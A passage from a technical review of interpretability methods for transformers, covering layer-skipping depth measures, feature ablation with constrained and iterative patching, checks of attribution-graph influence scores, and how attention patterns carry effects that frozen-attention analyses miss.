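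*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reports some evidence to the contrary. It tests models on questions about family relationships, which get harder as more relationships have to be combined. Some of the larger pretrained models reached plausible answers in fewer layers on easier questions, and models generally used more layers to bring information together across tokens as the number of relationships grew. The evidence was limited for pretrained models but clearer for models fine-tuned on the task. The disagreement may come partly from the measurements, since this study used the logit lens and patched activations between runs, while the depth score averages the effects of skipping whole layers. An average over the whole model might barely change if a harder problem used only a few extra layers.

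The depth score can also overstate how deeply a model computes. When Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, the effects of skipping layers suggested that the model now computed at much greater depth. But when they looked at individual problems, they found that the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. Because the measure takes the largest effect over all tokens, those few tokens were enough to raise it.

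*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) finds that how models use their depth varies with the task, the model and the metric, so it would be wrong to conclude that late layers matter little in general.

### Interventions on generated answers

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar set of experiments on text that the models wrote themselves. They gave each model ten GSM8K questions and let it generate an answer, always choosing the most likely next token. Their main model was Qwen3-8B-Base, and they repeated the work on two other Qwen 3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They used the same relative change in a layer's contribution, but combined it with four interventions:

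| Intervention | What changes | What recomputes | Summary over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ablation | The model skips layer $s$ on the prompt and the answer | All later layers | Average the contributions, then calculate the relative change |
| Prefill-only ablation | The model skips layer $s$ on the prompt only | All later layers, and layer $s$ on the answer | Same as above |
| Direct contribution | Layer $l$ receives its input without $c_s$ | Layer $l$ only | Calculate the relative change at each token, then average |
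| Direct contribution, later tokens | Same as above | Layer $l$ only | Same as above, over later generated tokens only |

Prefill-only ablation ablates a layer only during prefill, when the model processes the prompt before generating text. It resembles the version of Csordás and colleagues' experiment that skips a layer at earlier tokens, but the split between earlier and later tokens always falls at the end of the prompt. It shows whether the model still uses the layer's output on the question as it generates the answer.

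In all four experiments, skipping or removing middle layers tended to cause the largest changes, and the outermost layers had less influence. The influential region was narrow in Qwen 3 4B, broader in the 14B model, and broad and irregular in Gemma. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that middle layers turn information about individual words into more abstract relations, which later layers use. The interventions support the idea that later layers depend on the middle ones, but the claim that the middle layers pass on abstract relations relies on other evidence in the paper, such as classifiers that can recognise an abstract pattern from a layer's contribution even when the words are new.

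The low influence of the last layers agrees with the results of Csordás and colleagues. The low influence of the first layers is harder to reconcile with those results, and the choice of models alone can't explain the difference, because both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B. One possible reason is that the groups combined tokens differently. Csordás and colleagues took the largest change at any token. In the two skipping experiments, Zhang and colleagues averaged the contribution vectors over all tokens before comparing them. If skipping a layer shifts a later contribution in one direction at some tokens and in the opposite direction at others, the shifts cancel in the average. The direct-contribution experiments avoid this cancellation, but a large change at a few tokens still counts for less in an average than in a maximum.

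A model that skips a layer while generating text may choose a different next word, after which the clean and ablated runs contain different texts. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether the ablated model had to follow the original answer in the two skipping experiments. If it wrote its own answer, the measured change includes the effect of reading different words as well as the effect of the missing layer. The direct-contribution experiments start from a complete normal run, so they compare activations on the same text.

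The version for later tokens also measures something slightly different from its counterpart in the earlier paper. Zhang and colleagues describe removing the contribution only at generated tokens in the main text, but in the appendix they describe removing it as before and measuring only at later generated tokens. Either way, the contribution is missing at the tokens where they measure the target. A layer that used only what the source wrote at the same token would still show an effect, so a high value does not establish that information moved between tokens.

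### Protein models

In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same pattern appears in protein language models, which are transformers trained on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They studied 26 models from seven families. Two of the families predict the next amino acid, just as most of the models discussed so far predict the next token, so a position can never influence an earlier one. The others learn to fill in hidden or corrupted positions, using the sequence on both sides.

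Without a left-to-right order, there are no later tokens to measure, so the researchers changed the experiment. They hid 15% of the amino acids in each sequence and skipped a layer at randomly selected positions, covering 20% to 80% of the hidden ones and 20% to 80% of the visible ones. They then measured the effect at the remaining hidden positions. They did this four times for each of 40 random proteins and kept the largest effects. Measuring at all the remaining positions, hidden or visible, gave similar results.

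In most of the models, skipping a late layer had little effect on the layers after it. This pattern grew stronger with model size in several families. In ESM2, which predicts hidden amino acids, the pattern was faint at 35 million parameters and clear from 150 million. At 15 billion, the model could skip many layers in its second half with little effect on later ones. ProGen2, which predicts the next amino acid, showed the same trend. In ProGen3, which also predicts the next amino acid but routes each token through only some of its MLP subnetworks, the pattern did not grow stronger with size.

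All five model families that fill in hidden positions had a second region of low influence in their early layers. Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers may develop features at each position that other positions use only later. Their experiment would give such layers low values at first, because it measures only effects that cross from one position to another. The text model Qwen 3 32B showed a similar pattern, so early layers can have low influence without training on hidden positions.

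ESM3 differed most from the usual pattern. Skipping layers in its first half had little effect on later layers, and the late layers, though still weak, stood out less clearly. The model accepts a protein's three-dimensional structure as well as its sequence. When the researchers gave it only the sequence or only the structure of the same protein, the two sets of representations stayed similar through about the first 60% of the layers and then diverged. They propose that the early layers mainly bring the two kinds of input into a common form. The model's predictions of mutation effects also improved mostly after that point, which is consistent with the proposal but does not test it.

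The protein results are not an exact replication, because Siji and colleagues describe their outcome as the change in later layers' hidden states, meaning the stream itself. At a position where the model skipped nothing, the change in the stream entering layer $l$ is the sum of the changes in all the contributions between the source and the target:

$$
\bar{h}_l - h_l = \sum_{k=s+1}^{l-1} (\bar{c}_k - c_k)
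$$

Once skipping a layer changes the output of one later layer, the residual stream entering every layer after that can differ from its clean value, even if those layers add exactly what they added before. A band of high values in a heat map of these differences may therefore come from a change in a single layer's output. To find out which layers' outputs changed, a researcher would have to compare each layer's contribution with and without the skip.

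## Ablating a feature while earlier layers are clamped

Skipping a whole layer can show that layer 5 affects layer 12, but not which part of layer 5's output mattered. For more detail, researchers ablate single learned features. They draw the results as a graph whose nodes are features, where an edge from feature A to feature B means that ablating A changes B.

### Zeroing one feature and recomputing everything after it

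In the simplest version, the researcher zeroes one sparse-autoencoder feature, reruns the rest of the model, and records later features. In one experiment, a researcher placed a sparse autoencoder at the input to each of the 12 layers of the language model GPT-2 small. For a single prompt, they zeroed each feature in turn and recorded the changes in the features one layer later. They kept only the largest effects, treated each as an edge between two features, and dropped any edge that wasn't part of a chain of two or more. For the prompt "Copyright (C", this left four small graphs. One contained features active inside parentheses, two involved words beginning with C, and one involved acronyms.

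These graphs leave out much of what the model's predictions depend on. The predictions became much worse when the researcher ablated every feature outside the graphs. Ablating the features in the graphs slightly changed the output scores even on random web text, where those features should have been irrelevant, and the changes had no clear pattern. Almost any ablation changes something, so a researcher needs a rule for deciding which changes count as edges.

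Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, used an explicit rule. The study covers Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers that take the gene activity of a single cell as input. The procedure for each source feature is:

1. Run the model on a cell and save the residual stream after every layer.
2. Encode the stream at the source layer with that layer's autoencoder, set the feature to zero, and calculate how much the decoded vector changes.
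3. Add this change to the saved stream and recompute all later layers.
4. Encode the clean and ablated streams at each later layer, and subtract to get the change $\Delta_j$ in every later feature $j$.
5. Repeat for 200 cells.

Each pair of features then gets a score known as Cohen's $d$,

$$
d_j = \frac{\bar{\Delta}_j}{s_j}
$$

where $\bar{\Delta}_j$ is the average change over cells and $s_j$ is a standard deviation. A pair counts as an edge if $|d_j|$ is above 0.5 and the change has the same sign as the average in more than 70% of cells. Kendiukhov calls these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

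The paper describes $s_j$ as a pooled standard deviation, but the procedure stores only the mean and variance of the change, so $s_j$ appears to be the standard deviation of the change. In that case, $d$ measures the consistency of a change across cells rather than its size. A feature that falls by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005, has a $d$ of −2, while one that falls by 5, with a standard deviation of 12, has a $d$ of −0.42 and gets no edge. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the 70% criterion adds little, because a $d$ of 0.5 already implies that about 69% of cells change in the same direction.

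In Geneformer, 120 source features produced 52,116 edges to 26,338 later features. However, the paper's separate counts for the four source layers add up to 164,872 edges, and the main text doesn't explain the difference, so the density of the graph is hard to judge. In 80.1% of the edges, ablating the source lowered the target's activation. Kendiukhov calls these edges "inhibitory", though the source normally raises the target's activation.

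The autoencoders in this study decompose the residual stream, so the edges have the same problem as comparisons of whole streams after skipping a layer. A later feature's activation can fall because its encoder overlaps with the removed vector, even if the outputs of the layers in between don't change. Some edges, such as those from a DNA-metabolism feature at layer 5 to similar features at layers 6 and 10, may only reflect a vector that stayed in the stream.

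Each edge also measures a total effect, which combines all the routes between two features. Kendiukhov reports a chain from a DNA-damage feature at layer 0 to another at layer 5, and from there to a cell-division feature at layer 17. Ablating the layer 0 feature also lowered the layer 17 feature, with a $d$ of −2.30, and Kendiukhov takes this as evidence of a connection that bypasses layer 5. But the layer 5 feature could also change, so the whole effect could have passed through it. To test for a bypass, a researcher would have to hold the layer 5 feature at its clean value while ablating the layer 0 feature.

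As a check, Kendiukhov compared the edges with a separate graph of features that tend to be active together. Between 91% and 95% of the features at the receiving end of a causal edge were also targets in that graph, which Kendiukhov treats as support for both methods. But features chosen at random would have overlapped about as much, because nearly every feature was a target in the co-activation graph. At layer 5, 89.0% of features (4,101 of 4,608) were targets in that graph, and the overlap was 90.6%. At layer 11, both figures were 94.8%.

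The results also varied with the input. When Kendiukhov kept the same autoencoders but switched from a leukaemia cell line to a mixture of immune, kidney and lung cells, the average number of edges from a layer 0 feature to layer 5 fell from 236 to 75. The edge between the two DNA-damage features weakened from −3.84 to −1.30. A feature graph therefore describes how a model behaves on particular inputs, and a graph averaged over many inputs may not describe the model's behaviour on any of them well.

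### Features that write to several layers

An ordinary transcoder feature adds its output at one layer, so a researcher can ablate it by subtracting that output once. A cross-layer transcoder needs a different method. If $a^{k}$ stands for the feature activations at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$
\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}
$$

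A layer 1 feature has one decoder vector for layer 1, another for layer 2, and so on. Ablating it at a single layer would remove only part of its output. Rerunning the model and subtracting the feature's output at every layer can count the same effect twice.

For example, the residual stream might be a single number that starts at 0. The MLP of layer 1 adds 2, and the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 each add half of the stream they receive. A cross-layer feature reproduces all three outputs, so removing it should bring the stream back to 0.

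| Method | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Layer 3 adds | Final stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Subtract the feature's output at each layer while the model runs | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Set each MLP to its clean output minus the feature's output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, layer 2 receives 0 and so adds nothing. Subtracting the feature's output of 1 then removes a contribution that is already gone. The error is larger at layer 3, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that it can become significant over many layers.

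Double counting happens only if the later outputs depend on the earlier ones. If layers 2 and 3 computed their outputs directly from the prompt, subtracting at each layer would be correct. We can't tell from a cross-layer feature whether the outputs depend on each other, because the feature is trained only to reproduce the MLP outputs, whatever caused them. Setting each MLP's output to a precomputed value gives the right answer in both cases.

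For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues compared a graph built with ordinary transcoders to one built with a cross-layer transcoder. The first graph contained a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the second, features in layer 1 replaced them all. The second graph is easier to read, but if the model does amplify the concept layer by layer, the graph leaves out those steps.

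### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues' solution is *constrained patching*. To ablate a feature in layer $i$, the researcher picks a last layer $j$ and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save every MLP output, attention pattern and feature activation.
2. Choose a new value $a'$ for the feature, such as zero.
3. For each layer from $i$ to $j$, calculate the altered MLP output

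$$
\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (a' - a)\, w^{\ell}
$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the clean output, $a$ is the feature's clean activation, and $w^{\ell}$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$.

4. Clamp the MLPs of layers $i$ to $j$ to these altered outputs, and let only the MLPs after layer $j$ recompute.
5. Read later features with the transcoder's encoder and compare them with the clean run.

The researcher calculates the altered outputs once, from the clean run, so no MLP in the range can respond to the change and none of the feature's output is counted twice. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze attention patterns, as they do when they build the graph.

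For targets up to layer $j+1$, the result is a direct effect in the broad sense, which includes what frozen heads carry between positions. For targets beyond that layer, it can also include responses through the MLPs after the clamped range. No single $j$ captures everything the source does, because ending the range early leaves out what the source writes to later layers, while ending it late blocks the model's own responses over more layers.

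Ameisen and colleagues give the example of ablating a layer 1 feature with the clamp running through layer 5. This changes features in layer 3, because the stream they read now lacks part of the ablated feature's output. But the MLPs of layers 3 to 5 keep their precomputed outputs, so the change in layer 3 has little or no effect on what those layers add.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the transcoder describes the model perfectly. Feature A in layer 1 has an activation of 1 and writes only to layers 1 and 2. Feature B in layer 3 equals 0.5 + 1.5A and writes to layers 3 to 5. Feature C in layer 6 equals 0.8A + B.

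| Run | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 2.8 |
| A zeroed, layers 1–2 clamped | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A zeroed, layers 1–5 clamped | 0.5 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the encoder gives B a value of 0.5, while the MLPs of layers 3 to 5 still produce the output that matches a value of 2. C loses only the 0.8 it got directly from A. A researcher who saw B fall sharply and C fall only slightly might conclude that B hardly affects C, even though B accounts for most of C's activation.

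*Iterative patching* includes these further consequences. The researcher changes the source feature, calculates the new stream, and encodes it to get the next layer's new feature values, then repeats the last two steps through the range. They then put the resulting stream back into the model and run the remaining layers. In the example, B would fall to 0.5, its output would shrink accordingly, and C would fall to 0.5.

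Inside the range, though, the transcoder calculates the response instead of the model. Each round of encoding and decoding adds some error, which carries into the next round. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Iterative patching therefore estimates a total effect in a model that is partly an approximation. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing an individual edge because it limits indirect effects.

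### Do the ablations match the graph?

Ameisen and colleagues calculate each edge in their graphs from the transcoder's weights and the frozen parts of the model, rather than by ablating features one at a time. They use ablations afterwards to check the result. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, points out that this value remains informative even when the feature is inactive.

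To predict how much one feature affects another by all routes, Ameisen and colleagues calculate an *influence score*. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target. If $\hat{A}_{ts}$ is the resulting share of target $t$'s input that comes from source $s$, the influence of every feature on every other is

$$
B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I
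$$

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it.

In the example, C receives 0.8 from A and 2 from B, which are shares of 0.29 and 0.71. A provides 1.5 of B's 2, a share of 0.75. The influence of A on C is therefore 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.75 = 0.82. Zeroing A with only layers 1 and 2 clamped lowers C by 2.3 out of 2.8, which is also 0.82. With the clamp running through layer 5, C falls by only 0.8 out of 2.8, or 0.29, which is A's direct share.

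The two figures agree exactly because every connection in the example is positive. If A instead lowered C by 0.8 directly while still raising B, C's clean value would be 1.2 and zeroing A would reduce C to 0.5, a relative change of 0.58. The influence score would still be 0.82, because it adds the strengths of the two routes even though their effects partly cancel.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the influence scores on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph, clamping the source feature's layer and the next two, and recorded how downstream features changed. They divided the absolute change in each target feature by its original activation and compared the result with the influence score. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72. In their example plots, few pairs of features had a high score but no effect, or a low score but a large effect.

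Spearman's correlation compares rankings, so 0.72 means that pairs with higher scores tended to show larger effects. It doesn't measure how well the scores predicted the size of each effect, because multiplying every score by ten would leave the ranking unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues describe the choice of three layers as arbitrary, and another range could give a different correlation.

The correlation also combines nearby and distant targets. If the source is in layer 4, the clamp covers layers 4 to 6, and features up to layer 7 can receive only the direct effect. Features from layer 8 on can also respond through MLPs that recompute. A high correlation among nearby targets would be little evidence that the graph describes longer chains correctly. But some nearby targets have a high influence score because of two-step paths that the clamp blocks, so the test may understate the graph's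 accuracy for nearby targets. Separate correlations for nearby and distant targets would help to distinguish these possibilities.

A related test suggests that the longer paths carry information. Ameisen and colleagues compared three predictors of how much ablating a feature changes the model's output: the feature's influence score, its direct edge to the output, and its activation. The influence score predicted the effect best and the activation worst. The same comparison between pairs of features would show how much of the 0.72 depends on direct edges.

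### Which results count as confirmation

Suppose a graph contains the chain A → B → C. If a researcher suppresses A to test the first edge, B is almost guaranteed to fall, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. With attention frozen, the intervention changes the residual stream by the same decoder vectors that determine the edge's weight. If the clamp extends as far as B's layer, no MLP can alter the effect on B. If B didn't fall, the cause would more likely be a bug in the code than a mistake in the graph.

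The effect on C is a real test because it depends on how the model's own MLPs respond to the change, so the researcher has to end the clamp early enough for them to respond. In the earlier example, clamping layers 1 to 5 would confirm that A affects B but prevent testing whether the effect continues from B to C.

Ameisen and colleagues' experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows the difference. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", their graph showed one path that worked out the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, a group of features that respond to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 became weaker. Later features for sums ending in 5 and in 95 also weakened, while those for a sum of roughly 92 changed little. The changes in the later features are the stronger evidence because they suggest the model uses the intermediate result.

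The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, but the model answered 91. The pattern of changes between features matched the graph better than the exact answers did.

The choice of layer range makes such results harder to interpret. In most of their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues tried several end layers and reported the one with the largest effect on the output, which tends to exaggerate the typical effect. It may exaggerate the changes in intermediate features less, because the researchers didn't choose the range by those changes, but the changes are related to the effect on the output. Researchers can avoid this bias by fixing the range in advance, as in the test with 20 prompts, or by choosing it on one set of prompts and measuring the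 effect on another.

Varying the layer where the clamp ends can test where a graph places intermediate features. For a prompt that asks for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph showed that features for "Analytics" act mainly through features in layer 13 and later, which promote the letters of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected suppressing the "Analytics" features to have a steady effect while the clamp ended before layer 13, and a weaker effect as the clamp extended further and stopped the later features from passing on the change. If the graph had placed the intermediate features in layer 5, the effect would have been expected to weaken earlier.

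Many of these experiments also use interventions stronger than ablation. Ameisen and colleagues often set a group of features to −1 times their clean activations, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. They suspect that larger interventions are needed because the features capture only part of the mechanism. In the acronym example, the group promoting an answer with A as its second letter contained a single feature. Setting that feature to −1 times its activation had little effect on the output, but setting it to −5 times its activation did change the output.

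The encoder never gives a feature a negative activation, so setting one to a negative value puts the model in a state that no prompt would produce by itself. Ablation shows how much a target depends on the source's activity on this prompt, while negative steering shows how the target responds to a push in the opposite direction. With A set to −1 and only layers 1 and 2 clamped, both B and C would end up below zero, and a ReLU would set each to 0, a drop of 100%. Zeroing A lowered B by only 75% and C by 82%.

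Repeating the intervention at several strengths can show whether negative steering behaves like a larger ablation. In the GPT-2 small experiment, the researcher multiplied one feature by a range of values and measured a feature in the next layer. The response was nearly linear apart from one sudden jump. The effect at one strength would therefore predict most of the others for that pair, but a single pair is weak evidence about chains that cross many layers.

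### Open tools and replications

Researchers can now run these experiments on several open models. In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library for building the graphs. According to *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote the library with Decode Research. The developers tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

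A more recent package listing, PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, includes cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, but only ordinary transcoders, one per layer, for the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. Each feature in these ordinary transcoders writes to a single layer, so a researcher can ablate it without double counting and needs a clamp only to separate direct from indirect effects.

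The library's default settings limit each graph to 7,500 features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the same limit and argues that the omitted features are unlikely to matter. But omitting features can break some paths between a source and a distant target, so when testing influence scores, it is worth varying the limit before concluding that the graph is wrong.

Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied cross-layer transcoders to a mechanism that researchers already understood. The company considers that it successfully replicated the method's ability to find interesting structure, but it also saw hints that different sparse models may break down the same mechanism differently. An effect measured between two features in one transcoder may therefore not be measurable in another, because the other transcoder may not contain both features.

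*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses ordinary transcoders to extend the graphs to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. The paper removes edges whose weight is below a small threshold. A weak edge can still belong to an important chain if the target depends on many weak inputs together. Ablating the sources of those inputs as a group would test for this.

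## Effects that pass through attention

Constrained patching and most other feature experiments freeze attention patterns, so they capture changes in the values a head copies but miss changes in where it attends, which its queries and keys determine.

### One formula for both routes

Regrouping the earlier formula for an attention head separates the two routes. With $x_j$ for the normalised residual stream at position $j$ as it enters the head, the output at position $i$ is

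$$
\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,u_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_{j \le i}(s_{ij})
$$

$$
s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad u_j = x_j W_V W_O
$$

The number $s_{ij}$ is the *attention score*. The vector $u_j$ is what the head would output if it attended only to position $j$. Researchers call the matrices that produce the scores the head's QK circuit, and those that produce $u_j$ its OV circuit. The source's output is part of $x$, so it can affect the head through the query, the keys, the values or all three.

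If an ablation changes the weights by $\Delta A_{ij}$ and the carried vectors by $\Delta u_j$, the head's output changes by

$$
\Delta\text{head}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\Delta u_j + \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\,u_j + \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\,\Delta u_j
$$

The first sum is the effect of changing the content the head moves, and the second is the effect of changing how much it attends to each position. The third is an interaction, which arises only at positions where both change. Freezing the attention pattern sets every $\Delta A_{ij}$ to zero, which leaves only the first sum.

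Suppose a head reads from two positions with attention scores of 2 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the values are the single numbers 1 and 0, and the output map leaves them unchanged, the head outputs 0.88. The source supplied the score of 2 by writing to the key at the first position, and had no influence on the values. Ablating the source lowers that score to 0, so each position gets a weight of 0.5 and the output falls to 0.5. If the attention pattern is frozen during the ablation, the output stays at 0.88 and the measured effect is zero.

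Freezing the attention pattern also poorly measures the effect of sources that stop a head from reading a position. Suppose a source lowers the first position's score from 0 to −4, giving that position a weight of 0.02. Ablating the source would raise the weight to 0.5, but freezing the pattern keeps it at 0.02, so any change in the value at that position is multiplied by 0.02 in the output.

### Why researchers freeze the pattern

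Freezing the attention pattern makes the direct links between features linear, because the head's output becomes a sum of the carried vectors with fixed weights. If the pattern can change, doubling a source's output may not double its effect. In the example, increasing the score by two raises the output from 0.50 to 0.88, but increasing it by two more would raise it only to 0.98.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that OV circuits and transcoders together form a linear graph without approximating any nonlinear function, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to find and evaluate a circuit. For a given input, the graph describes exactly how the activations add up, but it can still predict the wrong effect for an ablation that changes the attention pattern in the real model.

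The other reason is that freezing splits a hard problem in two. Researchers can first ask what a model does given its attention patterns, and then why its heads attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues adopted this division from earlier work on attention-only models. They use their graphs to study the first question and leave the second for a separate analysis of the QK circuits.

### Two prompts where the graph misses the mechanism

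Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless". One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects "Sally" features at the earlier mention directly to features that promote "Sally" as the next word. This shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word rather than another.

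The likely mechanism is induction, in which a head attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current one. The first "Aunt" matters because it changes the key at "Sally". If a researcher ablated the features at the first "Aunt" with attention patterns frozen, the induction head would still attend to "Sally" as strongly as before. The features that promote "Sally" might barely change, even though the ablation would have removed the match that led the head to attend there.

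The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. In the graph, this answer comes from a feature active on the tokens that follow "(B)", but the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Three features found in further investigation seem to mark the correct option. Interventions showed that these features are crucial, but the graph omits their effect because it runs through attention patterns.

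Less dramatic omissions are easy to overlook. The graph for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group" shows the word "National" having hardly any influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where attention heads attend.

Constrained patching can't reveal such omissions, because it freezes the attention patterns too. Ameisen and colleagues also chose case studies in which attention patterns were not the main part of the computation, so the success of those graphs is weak evidence about how often effects through queries and keys matter elsewhere.

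### Measuring the omitted route

Path patching can target a head's query, key and value inputs separately. To measure the direct effect of a source on a later head, a researcher can:

1. Save the clean stream that enters the head, and make a second version in which the substitute replaces the source's output.
2. Compute the query from the second version, keep the clean keys and values, and record the change in the head's output.
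3. Do the same for the keys alone and for the values alone.
4. Repeat with the query and keys changed together, and then with all three changed.

The joint runs are necessary because the score is a product of query and key. If a source supplies a matching signal to both, removing it from either one can destroy the match, so adding the separate effects counts the same loss twice.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues patched the query, key and value inputs separately to test an account of induction heads. Their model had two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs, and two heads in the second layer performed induction. In the simplest account, an induction head's value depends only on the token it copies, its query only on the current token, and its keys only on a first-layer head that records the previous token. For each input, they kept the paths named in this account and ran all the other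 paths on a different, randomly chosen text. They then refined the account to let first-layer heads also pass on information from the same position or, for keys, from the token just before it.

| Account tested | Value input | Query input | Key input | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Refined | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

On this scale, 100% means the loss on every token stayed the same as in the original model, and 0% means the account did no better than treating the two heads as unimportant. The refinement helped a lot with values but hardly at all with keys, so the researchers concluded that the keys must also depend on earlier tokens. Letting queries and keys draw on the last three tokens raised their joint score from 52.5% to 59.5%. One of the two heads also seemed to attend to words that are generally likely to recur, whether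 or not the preceding words matched.

The separate results don't add up to the joint one. In the first row, the value, query and key inputs fall short of 100% by 35.9, 51.3 and 46.7 points, a total of 133.9, but the joint account falls short by only 71.8. Interactions between the inputs or the choice of metric could explain this. The metric averages the absolute change in loss, so if patching the keys raises the loss on a token and patching the values lowers it, both count as errors when measured separately but partly cancel when done together. Measuring the signed change in a later component's activation would avoid this problem with the metric.

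A cheaper approach is to compare ablated runs with attention patterns frozen and free. As with other frozen routes, the difference can include interactions, so it isn't a clean share of the total effect. Suppose the source in the two-position example supplies both the score of 2 and the value of 1 at the first position:

| What the ablation changes | Weights | Value at first position | Output | Change |
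|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean run) | 0.88, 0.12 | 1 | 0.88 | – |
| Values only (pattern frozen) | 0.88, 0.12 | 0 | 0 | −0.88 |
| Keys only | 0.50, 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.38 |
| Keys and values (pattern free) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.88 |

Changing the keys alone lowers the output by 0.38, yet the frozen and free runs give the same result because the ablation removes the value, so where the head reads no longer matters. If the ablation only halved the value, the frozen run would give −0.44 and the free run −0.63. The difference, −0.19, is half the effect of changing the keys alone.

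Subtracting the frozen run from the free run gives the formula's second sum plus the interaction, whereas patching only the queries and keys gives just the second sum. Reporting both results lets readers calculate the interaction by subtraction.

When the target is many layers later, the result also depends on which heads are frozen. Freezing every head between source and target removes all changes in attention, including those in heads that merely respond to an earlier head. Freezing a single head isolates that head's pattern, but other heads may then compensate. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to change the attention of roughly 3–10% of heads to alter the answer to the "Aunt Sally" prompt. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one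 head stops attending to the name, later heads start to, but they left a detailed test for future work.

Researchers can also change a head's attention pattern while keeping its values fixed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares Pythia models before and after they acquire an ability during training. It combines a head's attention pattern from the later version with the values from the earlier version, and ranks heads by how much this changes the probability of the correct token. The patterns here differ because of further training, but the same swap works with patterns from a clean and an ablated run.

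Many of the top-ranked heads had just learned to attend to the first token of the text, a common default called an attention sink. The paper discards a head if its attention weight on the first token grew at every position in the sample. For an ablation, a similar check would show whether the source directed the head's attention to a particular token or only away from the first one.

### Attributing scores to pairs of features

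Measuring the route shows how much it matters, but not which earlier components are responsible for the pattern. Since the stream is a sum of contributions, the score splits into one term for every pair of components:

$$
s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_a \sum_b o_a^{\,i}\, W_Q W_K^\top \big(o_b^{\,j}\big)^\top
$$

Here $o_a^{\,i}$ is what component $a$ contributes to the head's normalised input at the reading position, and $o_b^{\,j}$ is what component $b$ contributes at the position the head reads from. A positive term raises the score and a negative one lowers it. There is one term for each pair, so 100 active features at each position give 10,000 terms for a single score.

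Kamath and colleagues applied this decomposition to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with features from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. To find the heads worth explaining, they also calculated *head loadings*, which measure how much of a link between two features each head carries. The number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features, so they linked only features in adjacent layers. A drawback is that links through MLPs are no longer linear.

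They then returned to both failed prompts. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads seemed to combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only where those heads computed their keys, leaving the values unchanged. This intervention acts on the route that frozen patterns omit. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

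For the multiple-choice question, the heads tended to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the context called for choosing an option. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, and they consider the mechanism validated. They could not work out how the model recognised 1945 as the correct year, because reconstruction errors hid the inputs from other tokens.

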